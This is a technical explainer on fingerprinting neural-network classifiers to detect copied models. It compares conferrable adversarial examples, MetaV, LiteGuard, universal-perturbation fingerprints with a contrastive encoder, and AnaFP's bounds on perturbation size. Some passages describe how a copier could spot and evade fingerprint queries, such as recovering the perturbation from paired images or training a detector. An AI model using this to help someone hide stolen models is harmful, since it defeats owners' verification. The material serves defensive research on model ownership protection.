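$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim D}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr] \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_N(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_i(x), y)$$

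where $D$ is the distribution of all models that an example might meet and $f_1, \dots, f_N$ are the models in the ensemble. The attacker can only optimise $L_N$, but success depends on $L_P$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 adjustable values, three for each of its 1,024 pixels, and the ensemble has only 36 models. It isn't surprising that the search can satisfy all 36 through details that other models don't share.

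The same analysis bounds the gap, and the bound tightens as the ensemble gains models and as those models become less dependent on one another. Experiments on ordinary attacks in *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) are consistent with this. Success on unseen classifiers rose steadily with the number of models in the ensemble, and results from small ensembles varied greatly with the choice of models. Lukas and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would improve their scores on unseen models.

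Neither of the two studies of ordinary attacks involved fingerprints, though. An attacker needs only one sample of models, all of which the example should fool, while the owner of a fingerprinted model needs a sample of derived models and another of independent ones. If the derived models are too similar to each other, the fingerprint misses copies made in other ways. If the independent models are too similar, the fingerprint matches innocent models with architectures that the owner didn't think of, which is more serious because it leads to a false accusation.

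A fingerprint can be useful even if its inputs have modest conferrability scores on unseen models. Suppose that each input in a fingerprint of 100 fools 80 percent of copies and 50 percent of independent models. Each input has a conferrability score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, but the average copy matches 80 inputs and the average independent model matches 50. A threshold can separate the two groups if individual models stay close enough to their group's average. Lukas and colleagues separated retrained copies from independent models perfectly (an AUC of 1.0), even though their independent models matched more than half of the fingerprint.

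### Comparison with ordinary attacks

Using an ensemble is worthwhile only if simpler attacks, which aren't designed for conferrability, don't produce equally conferrable examples. Lukas and colleagues compared their Conferrable Ensemble Method with three attacks that use only the source model: the one-step fast gradient method (FGM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. On models outside the ensemble, the method's examples had higher average conferrability scores than those of all three attacks.

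These attacks struggle to score highly because they use no information about independent models, so they can affect the score only through how strongly they transfer in general. An attack that goes far past the source model's boundary tends to fool every model, including the independent ones, which lowers the score. The score also drops if an attack stops just across the boundary, since it may then fool only the source model and not the models derived from it. An ordinary attack between these extremes will reach a moderate score, but it has no way to raise the transfer rate to derived models while lowering the rate to independent ones.

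The advantage was smaller in a later comparison by another group. In *Are You Stealing My Model?*, Guan, Liang and He (2022) compared conferrable examples with IPGuard, which needs no pools of models. On CIFAR-10 copies extracted from labels, the AUC was 0.83 for conferrable examples and 0.81 for IPGuard. On copies extracted from full probabilities, the AUCs were 0.90 for conferrable examples and 0.81 for IPGuard.

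### The cost of the model pools

Training the pools takes the most computation. The 18 derived models in the CIFAR-10 ensemble are no quicker to train than the others, because learning from the source model's labels takes as long as learning from correct ones. If the pool models are as large as the source model, the fingerprint requires roughly 36 times as much computation as the model it protects. For their second dataset, 100 classes of shrunken ImageNet pictures, Lukas and colleagues trained another 29 models. They had four P100s, data-centre graphics processors from 2016. They describe training the pools as a one-time effort, since the same ensemble can generate any number of fingerprint inputs, but concede that it may require too much computation for some owners.

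Guan and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10. Conferrable examples took 25,537 seconds, or about seven hours, including the time to train the pool of models. IPGuard took 456 seconds. One of their two methods took 2,380 seconds, because it trains a few derived models to find pictures that the source model and its copies both get wrong. The other, which needs neither a pool of models nor adversarial examples, took 4.45 seconds. It cuts and pastes patches between ordinary pictures, then compares the correlations among the source model's outputs on these composites with the correlations among the suspect model's outputs.

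Seven hours is a short time to spend protecting a valuable model, but CIFAR-10 networks are quick to train, and networks for larger images take longer. *MetaV* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that training just over 100 suspect models on ImageNet would take more than 50 days on mid-range hardware. That estimate is for the models needed to evaluate a fingerprint, but an owner who wants an ensemble of 36 would also face a long training time. For the largest current models, most owners could not realistically train even one more of the same size.

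### Later methods and smaller pools

MetaV also learns from two pools of models, but it doesn't use adversarial examples. The owner passes a set of inputs, whose values are all adjustable, through a model, joins the outputs into one list and feeds it to a small network, the verifier, which predicts whether the model is derived from the owner's. Training adjusts the inputs and the verifier together until the verifier classifies the models in both pools correctly. The method doesn't depend on classes or decision boundaries, so it also works on networks that predict a number or generate images.

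Pan and colleagues report that MetaV constructs a fingerprint in 202 seconds, against more than 2,860 for conferrable examples. The 202 seconds cover training the inputs and the verifier but not the pools of models, which were no smaller than those used for conferrable examples. For a classifier of skin lesions, they built 70 derived and 70 independent models, and used a random half of the 140 to construct the fingerprint and the rest to test it. Many of the derived models took very little computation to make, since 48 were pruned versions of the source model and eight were fine-tuned or partly retrained. The other 14 were distilled into new networks, and 60 of the independent models were trained for the task from scratch. A random half of the 140 would include about 37 of these 74 models, almost exactly the number that Lukas and colleagues trained. MetaV's results also improved steadily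 as the pool grew, so it too needs many models.

Pan and colleagues suggest ways to obtain independent models with less computation. An owner can train smaller networks on the same data, fine-tune models downloaded from public collections, or add public models made for unrelated tasks. These models are less useful if they resemble real competitors less closely, because close competitors are the most likely to be mistaken for copies.

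*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) substantially reduced the number of models that must be trained. In its smallest setting, the derived pool starts with only the source model, and the independent pool starts with one network trained from scratch. LiteGuard then adds checkpoints, which are snapshots of a network saved during training, to both pools. For CIFAR-100, these come from every 20th epoch (pass through the training data) between the 400th and the 600th. An owner who saved the source model's checkpoints has to train only one extra model.

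Checkpoints from the middle of training onwards worked best, because they classify well but still differ from one another. Very early checkpoints classify almost at random, and very late ones are nearly identical to the finished network.

LiteGuard also reduces overfitting by changing the verifier. MetaV trains all its inputs together with one large verifier. For 100 inputs of CIFAR-100 size, a hundred classes and the layer width that Pan and colleagues use, that comes to about 1.3 million values adjusted jointly to fit a handful of models. LiteGuard gives each input $x_m$ its own verifier, which is just a weighted sum of the model's outputs squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and averages the results:

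$$s(\hat{M}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \sigma\bigl(\langle w_m, \hat{M}(x_m)\rangle\bigr)$$

Each pair of input and verifier trains separately, with 3,072 values for the picture and 100 weights, so 3,172 in all.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 91 derived and 100 independent CIFAR-100 models that were not used in training. With one trained model in each pool, LiteGuard had an AUC of 0.936 and MetaV had 0.676. LiteGuard's two changes to MetaV contributed about equally: MetaV with LiteGuard's small verifiers reached 0.793, and LiteGuard with MetaV's large verifier reached 0.809. LiteGuard's AUC fell steadily as more inputs shared each verifier, down to 0.853 for groups of 50.

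Testing with only one model in each pool puts MetaV at a disadvantage, because it relies on large pools. A fairer comparison lets each method use as many models as it needs. On a task of predicting molecular properties, LiteGuard reached an AUC of 0.858 with two trained models in each pool, while MetaV needed ten to reach 0.849. With five, LiteGuard reached 0.944 and nearly equalled MetaV with 30. LiteGuard therefore needed only a fifth or a sixth as many trained models for similar results.

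Yang and colleagues did not test conferrable examples, so nobody knows whether checkpoints would also let the Conferrable Ensemble Method work with smaller pools. Checkpoints of independent models look easy to add, since MetaV also improved when it used them. The derived pool is harder, because checkpoints of the source model resemble copies made by altering its weights but not copies made by extraction. On CIFAR-100, LiteGuard's AUC was at least 0.955 for five kinds of altered copy but 0.786 for distilled ones. The 18 networks that Lukas and colleagues train on the source model's labels are the kind of copy LiteGuard has most trouble recognising, so an owner who expects extraction may find it hard to avoid training such networks.

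## Fingerprinting with universal perturbations

Peng and colleagues build their fingerprint from one universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which the owner computes on the source model alone. The owner adds it to 100 ordinary pictures, records how the suspect model's outputs change, and uses a small trained network, the encoder, to compare those changes with the source model's. The method still needs some derived and independent models, but only to train the encoder.

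### Computing the perturbation

The standard algorithm, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, starts with an empty perturbation, $v = 0$, and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If adding $v$ already changes the network's label for a picture, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that carries the perturbed picture to the decision boundary, adds it to $v$, and brings the sum back within the size limit $\xi$:

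$$v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{\xi}(v + \Delta v_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{\xi}$ replaces a vector that is too long with the nearest one within the limit. The algorithm goes through the set several times, until $v$ changes the labels of a large enough share of the pictures. Peng and colleagues used UAPs with a success rate above 80 percent.

Geng and colleagues needed 4 hours and 40 minutes to generate a UAP fingerprint for a ResNet-18, compared with 59 seconds for IPGuard. Yang and colleagues measured a similar time and attributed it to repeated passes over the whole training set, but an owner may not need the whole set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 pictures for most of their results, about ten for each ImageNet class. With only 500, fewer than one per class, they still made a UAP that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30 percent of new pictures.

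### Comparing the UAPs of two models

A network has many UAPs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five for GoogLeNet by reshuffling the pictures, and no two of them had a normalised inner product above 0.1. (This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Since even two UAPs of the same network don't match, the owner can't test for copying by computing one UAP on each model and comparing them.

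A network's UAPs come from a shared subspace, a limited set of directions within the space of all possible perturbations. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) gives a geometric reason. Around most pictures, the decision boundary bends towards the picture along certain shared directions, so a step in one of them soon crosses the boundary. UAPs behave like random draws from the subspace that these directions span. Such draws can be nearly perpendicular to each other. For example, two random directions in a subspace of 100 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.1. Even 100 dimensions would be very few compared with the 150,528 of a typical ImageNet input.

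Peng and colleagues propose that a copy's subspace resembles the source model's subspace more than an independent model's does. To test this, they computed 784 UAPs for each FashionMNIST model, which is the number of pixels in an image. They then applied singular-value decomposition to the source model's UAPs. This finds the direction along which the UAPs' squared components have the largest sum, then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. The resulting directions $u_1, \dots, u_r$ are in order of importance.

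The next step is to measure how much of each model's UAPs lies along each direction. For the suspect model's UAPs $v_S^1, \dots, v_S^L$ and the direction $u_m$, this amount is the sum of the squared projections, $\sum_i (v_S^i \cdot u_m)^2$. The inconsistency between the suspect model $S$ and the source model $M$ adds up the squared differences between the two models' amounts:

$$\mathrm{Inconsist}_M(S) = \sum_{m=1}^{r}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}(v_S^i \cdot u_m)^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{L}(v_M^j \cdot u_m)^2\right)^2$$

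Suppose each model has ten UAPs of length 1 and there are only two directions. The source model's amounts are 9 and 1, a copy's are 8 and 2, and an independent model's are 6 and 4. The copy's inconsistency is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, and the independent model's is $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$.

On FashionMNIST, extracted copies had about a third of the inconsistency of independent models. The formula squares the differences, so the independent models' differences were typically only about 1.7 times as large as the copies'. The copies' projections on the five most important directions were close to the source model's, but the independent models' projections also loosely followed the same directions. The two groups therefore differ only in degree, and the measurement doesn't support the assumption that independently trained models have unrelated UAPs.

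The 784 UAPs formed a matrix of full rank, so they span the whole space of images. "Low-dimensional" must therefore mean that most of their length lies along a few directions.

### Querying in pairs

The owner can't repeat this measurement on a real suspect, because computing UAPs requires the model's weights. It would also be slow for larger pictures, since CIFAR-10 would require 3,072 UAPs per model. Peng and colleagues therefore use queries to test whether the source model's UAP also works as a UAP on the suspect. If it does, adding it should sharply lower the suspect's confidence in the original class of most pictures; otherwise, the perturbed pictures should mostly stay away from the suspect's boundaries.

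For a model $f$, a UAP $v$ and $n$ pictures, the fingerprint is the list of outputs for each picture without and with the UAP:

$$\mathcal{F}(f, v, (x_1, \dots, x_n)) = [f(x_1), f(x_1+v), \dots, f(x_n), f(x_n+v)]$$

Each output is a full set of class probabilities. With 100 pictures and ten classes, the fingerprint contains $100 \times 2 \times 10 = 2{,}000$ numbers and takes 200 queries to collect. Peng and colleagues recommend using 20 such fingerprints for a decision. If each uses different pictures, that takes 4,000 queries, which is 20 times the limit that Geng and colleagues set.

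The choice of pictures matters because a UAP tends to push many classes towards the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's UAP moved most ImageNet classes to several dominant labels. Pictures chosen at random could therefore probe the same part of the boundary repeatedly. To spread them out, Peng and colleagues sort all the source model's training pictures into 100 groups by their last-layer values and pick one picture from each group. They use K-means, an algorithm that puts each point in the group whose centre is nearest.

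Peng and colleagues point out that queries made from training pictures could reveal what the owner trained on, and that other pictures of the same kind would work too.

Using one perturbation throughout makes the queries easier to detect, though. A copier who notices the same picture both with and without the perturbation can subtract one from the other to recover the UAP, except at pixels clipped to the valid range, and could then recognise the remaining perturbed queries. An owner could make this harder by sending the two versions of each picture at different times and from different accounts.

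### One picture worked through

The example below uses a picture of an ankle boot and, to keep the lists short, only three classes. The probabilities are invented and are given in the order "ankle boot", "sneaker", "sandal". The last column gives the cosine similarity between each model's six numbers and the source model's, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional.

| Model | Without the UAP | With the UAP | Similarity to source model |
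|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Extracted copy | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.18, 0.76, 0.06 | 0.996 |
| Independent model A | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.70, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Independent model B | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.97 |

All four models correctly classify the plain picture as a boot. With the UAP added, the source model and the copy switch to "sneaker". Independent model A keeps the right label, though its confidence drops, so it is easy to tell apart from the copy. Independent model B also switches to "sneaker", though with less confidence, and its raw similarity to the source model is only slightly lower than the copy's.

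Cases like model B are common because UAPs transfer between networks. On ImageNet, the UAP for VGG-16 changed 78.3 percent of that network's labels and 73.1 percent of the labels given by VGG-19, a separately trained network with a similar design. The evidence for copying therefore has to come from the pattern over all 100 pictures, including which ones switch, to which labels and how far.

Raw similarity is also an imprecise measure of that pattern, because half of every fingerprint consists of answers to unperturbed images, on which any two good classifiers mostly agree. This agreement raises all the scores and leaves little difference between the scores of copies and independent models. A useful comparison has to give less weight to the answers that all good classifiers share.

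### Training the encoder

The encoder $E$ is a network that turns a fingerprint into a shorter vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their encoded fingerprints:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f_a, f_b) = \cos\bigl(E(\mathcal{F}_a), E(\mathcal{F}_b)\bigr)$$

Peng and colleagues average this score over all the fingerprints they collect from a suspect. Training aims for a score close to 1 between the source model and its copies, and a low score between the source model and independent models.

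For each dataset, they trained the encoder on the source model, five extracted copies and five independent models. Eleven models would give only eleven fingerprints, so they generated 200 versions, or views, of each fingerprint, for a total of 2,200 training examples. Each view keeps the same UAP but replaces the chosen pictures with others to which the source model responds similarly. Views of one fingerprint were more similar to each other than to fingerprints of other models in the same group, so they work as variations on a single model's behaviour.

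The fingerprints of the source model and its copies get one label, and those of all the independent models get another. Supervised contrastive learning then pulls the encoded vectors of examples with the same label together and pushes the others apart. For a batch of encoded fingerprints $z_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} -\frac{1}{|\Psi(i)|}\sum_{\mu \in \Psi(i)} \log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_\mu)/\tau}}{\sum_{\nu \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_\nu)/\tau}}$$

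where $\Psi(i)$ is the set of other examples in the batch with the same label as example $i$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is again the cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction compares the similarity to one example of the same kind with the similarities to everything else in the batch.

Suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and a batch contains one fingerprint each of the source model, a copy and an independent model. If the source model's similarity is 0.9 to the copy and 0.2 to the independent model, the fraction is $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8}+e^{0.4})$, or about 0.80, and the source model's term in the loss is 0.22. If the independent model's similarity is also 0.9, the fraction drops to 0.5 and the term rises to 0.69. Training can lower it again only by moving the independent model's vector away from the other two.

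The views bring the number of examples to 2,200, but these all come from the same eleven networks, so the encoder can learn quirks of those networks that don't generalise. Yang and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting in MetaV, whose verifier also works on the joined outputs for all inputs. On two of their tasks, adding more inputs to MetaV's fingerprint first raised its AUC and then lowered it.

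The tests by Peng and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because the encoder separated copies from independent models in architectures that were not in its training set, though it did best on the architecture it was trained on. Across four CIFAR-10 architectures, the average similarity of independent models ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, while copies stayed at about 0.99. However, the tests included no independent models with the source model's architecture, which are the ones an encoder would be most likely to mistake for copies.

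### What the ablations show

Peng and colleagues varied the parts of the method one at a time. The gap in similarity between copies and independent models widened as they added pictures, up to about 70, then levelled off. They chose to use 100. Overlap in training data between the source model and independent models made no difference.

Many services return only the most likely labels. The gap persisted when the suspect model returned only its top label. It grew as the suspect returned more confidence values, up to three, and then stayed stable. The top three values added up to 0.9996 on average, so the values for the remaining classes could add little. An owner can therefore use the method on a service that returns labels without probabilities, but the gap will be smaller.

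A universal perturbation had an advantage over individual ones for each picture even before the fingerprints were encoded. Peng and colleagues made the individual perturbations with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest way across the nearest boundary. They then plotted the raw fingerprints of both kinds with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a plane so that similar items lie close together. Fingerprints made with the UAP formed separate clusters for the source model, its copies and independent models, while those made with individual perturbations were mixed together.

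Training an encoder is useful even when the raw fingerprints already form clusters, because the source model's cluster was separate from both its copies' cluster and the independent models'. An owner who only measured distances would find that every suspect differed from the source model, and would still have to decide which differences matter. The encoder learns to ignore the differences between the source model and its copies.

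Peng and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, without any information about which models were copies. Its output formed three clusters, with no overlap between the source model and its copies. After contrastive training, the source model and its copies lay in one cluster, with the independent models on the opposite side. They consider contrastive training vital to their near-perfect detection rate. The comparison is based on plots, so it doesn't show how much lower the AUC would be with the autoencoder.

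### Reusing an encoder for another source model

Training ten extra models is much less work than training 36, but a company protecting many models would have to repeat it for each one. Peng and colleagues tested whether an encoder trained for one FashionMNIST source model could protect a second, independently trained one. They computed a new UAP on the second source model, made ten copies of it, trained ten more independent models, and passed all their fingerprints through the first model's encoder. The average similarity to the second source model was 0.85 for the copies and 0.33 for the independent models.

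This suggests that part of what the encoder learns applies across source models. A model that responds strongly and consistently to a UAP made for another network may look much the same to the encoder whichever network that is. Peng and colleagues call the loss of separation slight, but the gap of 0.52 is well below the smallest gap they report for FashionMNIST with an encoder trained for its own source model, which was above 0.77. Both source models were also trained on the same dataset. An encoder can't be reused unchanged on a task with a different number of classes, because the fingerprints would have a different length.

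### Where the selectivity comes from

The algorithm computes the UAP using only the source model and a set of pictures. It has no term to discourage perturbations that also work on independent models, and many UAPs do work on them. Separating copies from independent models therefore depends largely on the encoder. The two groups respond differently to the UAP, and the encoder learns which differences indicate copying.

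The conferrable examples of Lukas and colleagues, by contrast, are themselves selective, so the owner only has to count matching labels.

*Queries, Representation & Detection* divides fingerprinting methods into three parts: selecting the queries, turning a model's answers into a compact representation, and comparing two representations to decide whether they match. The conferrable-example method relies on selective queries and uses the raw labels as the representation, while the UAP method uses much less selective queries and a learned representation.

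| | Conferrable examples | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One for each picture | One for all pictures |
| Purpose of the independent models | Shaping and filtering the inputs | Training the encoder |
| Extra models to train | 36 for CIFAR-10 | 10 |
| Answers used | Top label | Class probabilities, or top label with a smaller margin |
| Comparison | Match rate | Cosine similarity after encoding |

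Both methods rely on a sample of other models, which may be too narrow. If independent models of a new kind turn out to match a set of conferrable examples, the owner has to search for new inputs and query the suspect again. With the UAP method, the owner can instead add such models to the encoder's training set and rescore the answers already collected. However, a match rate is easier for an outsider to check, because a similarity score depends on a network that the owner trained.

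At least one later comparison may have left out the method's encoder. Peng and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.98 to 1.0, whereas Geng and colleagues and both papers by Yang and colleagues got between 0.72 and 0.91 when they used the method as a baseline. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, by Yang and colleagues, defines the AUC by match rates, which the original method doesn't use, and describes the baseline as generating UAPs as fingerprints, without mentioning an encoder. If Yang and colleagues compared labels directly, they tested the less selective half of the method, and some of the drop would come from the missing encoder.

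## How large the perturbation should be

An owner who builds a fingerprint from adversarial examples has to decide how far past the source model's decision boundary to push each one. *IPGuard* described the difficulty in 2019. A copier's alterations shift the boundary a little, so an altered copy can easily give a different label to an input that lies right on it. An input far from the boundary keeps its label in copies, but independent models tend to give it that label too. IPGuard therefore uses points near the boundary but not on it. It set the distance by experiment, as Yang and colleagues point out, and later methods did the same.

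### Match rates at different perturbation bounds

Lukas and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 by varying the perturbation bound $\epsilon$ of their conferrable examples. At each value they perturbed the same 100 test pictures, discarded any that failed to fool the source model, and tested the rest on five derived and five independent models from outside the ensemble. The smallest and largest bounds gave these averages:

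| Bound $\epsilon$ | Match rate, derived models (%) | Match rate, independent models (%) | Gap (points) | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85 | 42 | 43 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 98 | 75 | 23 | 0.24 |

In an image with 256 brightness levels, the smaller bound lets a pixel change by two or three levels and the larger one by about 38. The larger bound raised the match rate by 13 points for derived models and by 33 points for independent models. Derived models already gave most of the recorded labels at the smaller bound, so their match rate had little room to rise.

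The decision threshold has to depend on the bound. Lukas and colleagues set it by experiment at 63 percent for $\epsilon = 0.01$, 75 percent for 0.025, 84 percent for 0.05 and 87 percent for 0.1 and above. The threshold is at least 21 points from either group's average at $\epsilon = 0.01$ but only 11 or 12 points away at 0.15, which leaves about half as much room for variation within each group. An owner who kept the 63 percent threshold at $\epsilon = 0.15$ would accuse the average independent model of being a copy.

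Lukas and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.025$ for most of their CIFAR-10 experiments. At that value, the gap between well-trained derived and independent models was about 30 points. They presumably accepted a smaller gap in exchange for labels that survive more kinds of alteration.

A bound that suits one dataset may not suit another. At $\epsilon = 0.15$, independent models matched much less of the fingerprint on the 100 ImageNet classes than on CIFAR-10. With 100 classes there are more possible wrong labels, so two models that both misclassify a picture are less likely to give it the same label. The ImageNet examples may also have been more selective because the ensemble used to generate them included several architectures, whereas the CIFAR-10 ensemble had only one.

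### Detecting fingerprint queries

Larger perturbations also make fingerprint queries easier for a copier to spot and evade. Lukas and colleagues tested this by training a detector to distinguish ordinary pictures from adversarial examples made by three standard attacks, then running it on fingerprint inputs. For perturbation bounds up to 0.025, its AUC was 0.67, so in about a third of random pairs of an ordinary picture and a fingerprint input, it scored the ordinary picture as more likely to be adversarial. Detection improved as the bound grew.

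Such a weak detector is hard to use because fingerprint queries are rare. Suppose it flags 60 percent of fingerprint queries and 30 percent of ordinary ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.67 allows. If a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them from a fingerprint, the detector flags 60 fingerprint queries and almost 30,000 customer requests. Answering every flagged request at random would cut a match rate of 85 percent to about 40 percent, below every threshold given earlier, but it would also give random answers to nearly a third of customer requests.

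This test probably underestimates what a determined copier could do. A copier as capable as Lukas and colleagues assume could generate conferrable examples and train the detector on those instead of standard attacks.

### Upper and lower limits on the distance

Yang and colleagues try to calculate the right distance for each input instead of choosing one bound for all of them. Their method, AnaFP, starts from a training picture $x^a$, called an anchor, which the source model classifies correctly and with high confidence. The Carlini-Wagner attack then finds the smallest perturbation $\delta^*$ that changes the label, so the point $q = x^a + \delta^*$ lies on the source model's boundary. The fingerprint input lies further along the same line:

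$$x^* = x^a + \tau\,\delta^*, \qquad \tau > 1$$

The stretch factor $\tau$ controls how far past the boundary the input lies. At $\tau = 1.35$, for example, the input is 35 percent further from the anchor than the boundary is.

Yang and colleagues derive a lower limit on $\tau$ from the need to survive alterations and an upper limit from the need to leave independent models unaffected:

$$1 + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{logit}}}{c_g\,\|\delta^*\|} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m_{\min}}{2\,L_{\text{uniq}}\,\|\delta^*\|}$$

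The quantities describe the logits, the scores that a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities:

- $\|\delta^*\|$ is the length of the smallest perturbation, which is the distance from the anchor to the source model's boundary.
- $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ is the most that a copier's alterations change any class score at $x^*$. It has nothing to do with the perturbation bound $\epsilon$.
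- $c_g$ is the length of the gradient of the source model's margin at $q$. It measures how quickly the new label gains on the original one just past the boundary.
- $m_{\min}$ is the smallest margin by which any independent model prefers the correct label at the anchor.
- $L_{\text{uniq}}$ is the fastest rate, per unit of distance, at which any independent model's list of scores changes between the anchor and $x^*$.

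The lower limit on $\tau$ ensures that the new label still scores higher than the original one at $x^*$ in an altered copy. In the copy, the new label's score can fall by at most $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ and the original label's score can rise by at most the same amount, so the new label stays ahead if its lead in the source model is greater than $2\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$. This lead is zero at the boundary. Since $\delta^*$ is the shortest path to the boundary, it runs along the gradient, and the lead slightly past the boundary is approximately $(\tau - 1)\,c_g\,\|\delta^*\|$. Requiring this to exceed $2\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ and solving for $\tau$ gives the lower limit.

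The upper limit comes from the independent models. Each of them starts at the anchor with a margin of at least $m_{\min}$. Over the distance $\tau\|\delta^*\|$ to the fingerprint input, no score can change by more than $L_{\text{uniq}}\,\tau\,\|\delta^*\|$. In the worst case the correct label loses that much while another label gains it, so the remaining margin is at least

$$m_{\min} - 2\,L_{\text{uniq}}\,\tau\,\|\delta^*\|$$

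As long as this is positive, every independent model still gives the correct label and can't match the key.

The two limits may leave no room between them. In the following invented examples, only the independent models' smallest margin differs:

| Quantity | Anchor A | Anchor B |
|---|---|---|
| $\|\delta^*\|$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $c_g$ | 16 | 16 |
| $m_{\min}$ | 6 | 4.4 |
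| $L_{\text{uniq}}$ | 4 | 4 |
| Lower limit | 1 + 1.6/8 = 1.2 | 1 + 1.6/8 = 1.2 |
| Upper limit | 6/4 = 1.5 | 4.4/4 = 1.1 |

For anchor A, any stretch factor between 1.2 and 1.5 satisfies both conditions. The midpoint, 1.35, puts the input 0.675 from the anchor and 0.175 past the boundary. For anchor B, the stretch factor must be above 1.2 for the input to survive alteration, but above 1.1 an independent model might also change its label. AnaFP discards anchors like this.

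Multiplying both limits by $\|\delta^*\|$ shows what makes an anchor usable:

$$\|\delta^*\| + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{logit}}}{c_g} \;<\; \frac{m_{\min}}{2\,L_{\text{uniq}}}$$

The left side is the distance to the source model's boundary plus the extra distance that protects the label from alteration. The right side is the distance within which all independent models are certain to keep the correct label. A usable anchor must therefore be much closer to the source model's boundary than to any independent model's. Such anchors are probably uncommon, since Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries of separately trained networks tend to be close together.

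High-confidence anchors help because independent models usually classify them confidently too, which raises $m_{\min}$. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues got no valid inputs from anchors with a source-model margin below 2.5, three from anchors with a margin between 2.5 and 5, and 57 from anchors with a margin of 5 or more.

### From theoretical limits to estimates

The lower limit would not be a strict guarantee even if all these quantities were known exactly. The formula for the lead treats the source model's scores as linear near the boundary, an approximation that becomes less accurate as $\tau$ grows. The derivation also compares only the new label with the original one, so a third label could score higher than both in an altered copy. The upper limit is stricter than necessary because it requires independent models to keep the correct label, when any label other than the recorded one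 would be enough.

The owner can't know the exact values, because $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ depends on every possible copy, and $m_{\min}$ and $L_{\text{uniq}}$ depend on every possible independent model. Yang and colleagues estimate them from two pools of six models each. For CIFAR-10, the derived pool contains fine-tuned and distilled versions of the source model, and the independent pool contains two architectures with three random starts each. The limits can fail if a copy has been altered in a way that changes its scores more than in the six derived models, or if an independent model is more easily fooled than the six in the independent pool.

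AnaFP also approximates $L_{\text{uniq}}$ by measuring it only between the anchor and the boundary point $q$, although the fingerprint input lies beyond $q$, where an independent model's scores may change faster. The lower limit on $\tau$ itself depends on $\tau$, because $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ depends on the position of $x^*$, which depends on $\tau$. AnaFP therefore tries 500 evenly spaced values of $\tau$ between 1 and the upper limit and calculates the lower limit for each. Among the values that satisfy both limits, it picks the one farthest from its nearer limit, which leaves the most room for errors in the estimates.

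Pools of only six models risk overfitting, which Yang and colleagues addressed with LiteGuard. AnaFP is less prone to this than LiteGuard or the Conferrable Ensemble Method because it uses its pools only to set the stretch factor and choose which anchors to keep. The direction of each perturbation comes from the source model alone. Yang and colleagues found that results changed little once each pool had more than six models.

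The greatest departure from the theory is in how AnaFP uses the pool measurements. Using the smallest margin and the highest rate of change in the pool would make the upper limit hold for all six independent models, but it often leaves no valid stretch factor. Yang and colleagues therefore replace these extremes with quantiles. A margin quantile of 0.1 means a value that only about a tenth of the models fall below, and a rate quantile of 0.9 means one that only about a tenth exceed. At 0.5 and 0.5, both values are medians. On CIFAR-10 the choice had a large effect:

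| Margin quantile | Rate quantile | Valid inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The strictest settings left no fingerprint. Yang and colleagues set both values to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which left 56 inputs. With these values, about half of the independent models in the pool have a smaller margin than the upper limit assumes, and about half have scores that change faster. The limit therefore fits a typical independent model but is not guaranteed to hold for the most easily fooled ones.

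The relaxation affects only the condition that protects independent models. For $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$, Yang and colleagues always used the largest change in the pool, because the choice of quantile made almost no difference to the results. In a dispute, the calculation therefore offers more assurance to an owner trying to catch copies than to a competitor who trained a model independently.

Judging by the AUCs, much of AnaFP's success seems to come from averaging over many inputs. With only 11 inputs, a single unexpected answer shifts the match rate by nine percentage points. Going from 11 inputs to 56 raised the AUC even though the limits on each input were looser. The AUC stayed near its peak at 0.6 and 0.4, where the limits fail for most of the pool, and dropped clearly only when the settings admitted hundreds of poor inputs. Yang and colleagues recommend loosening the quantiles until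 about 20 to 100 inputs qualify.

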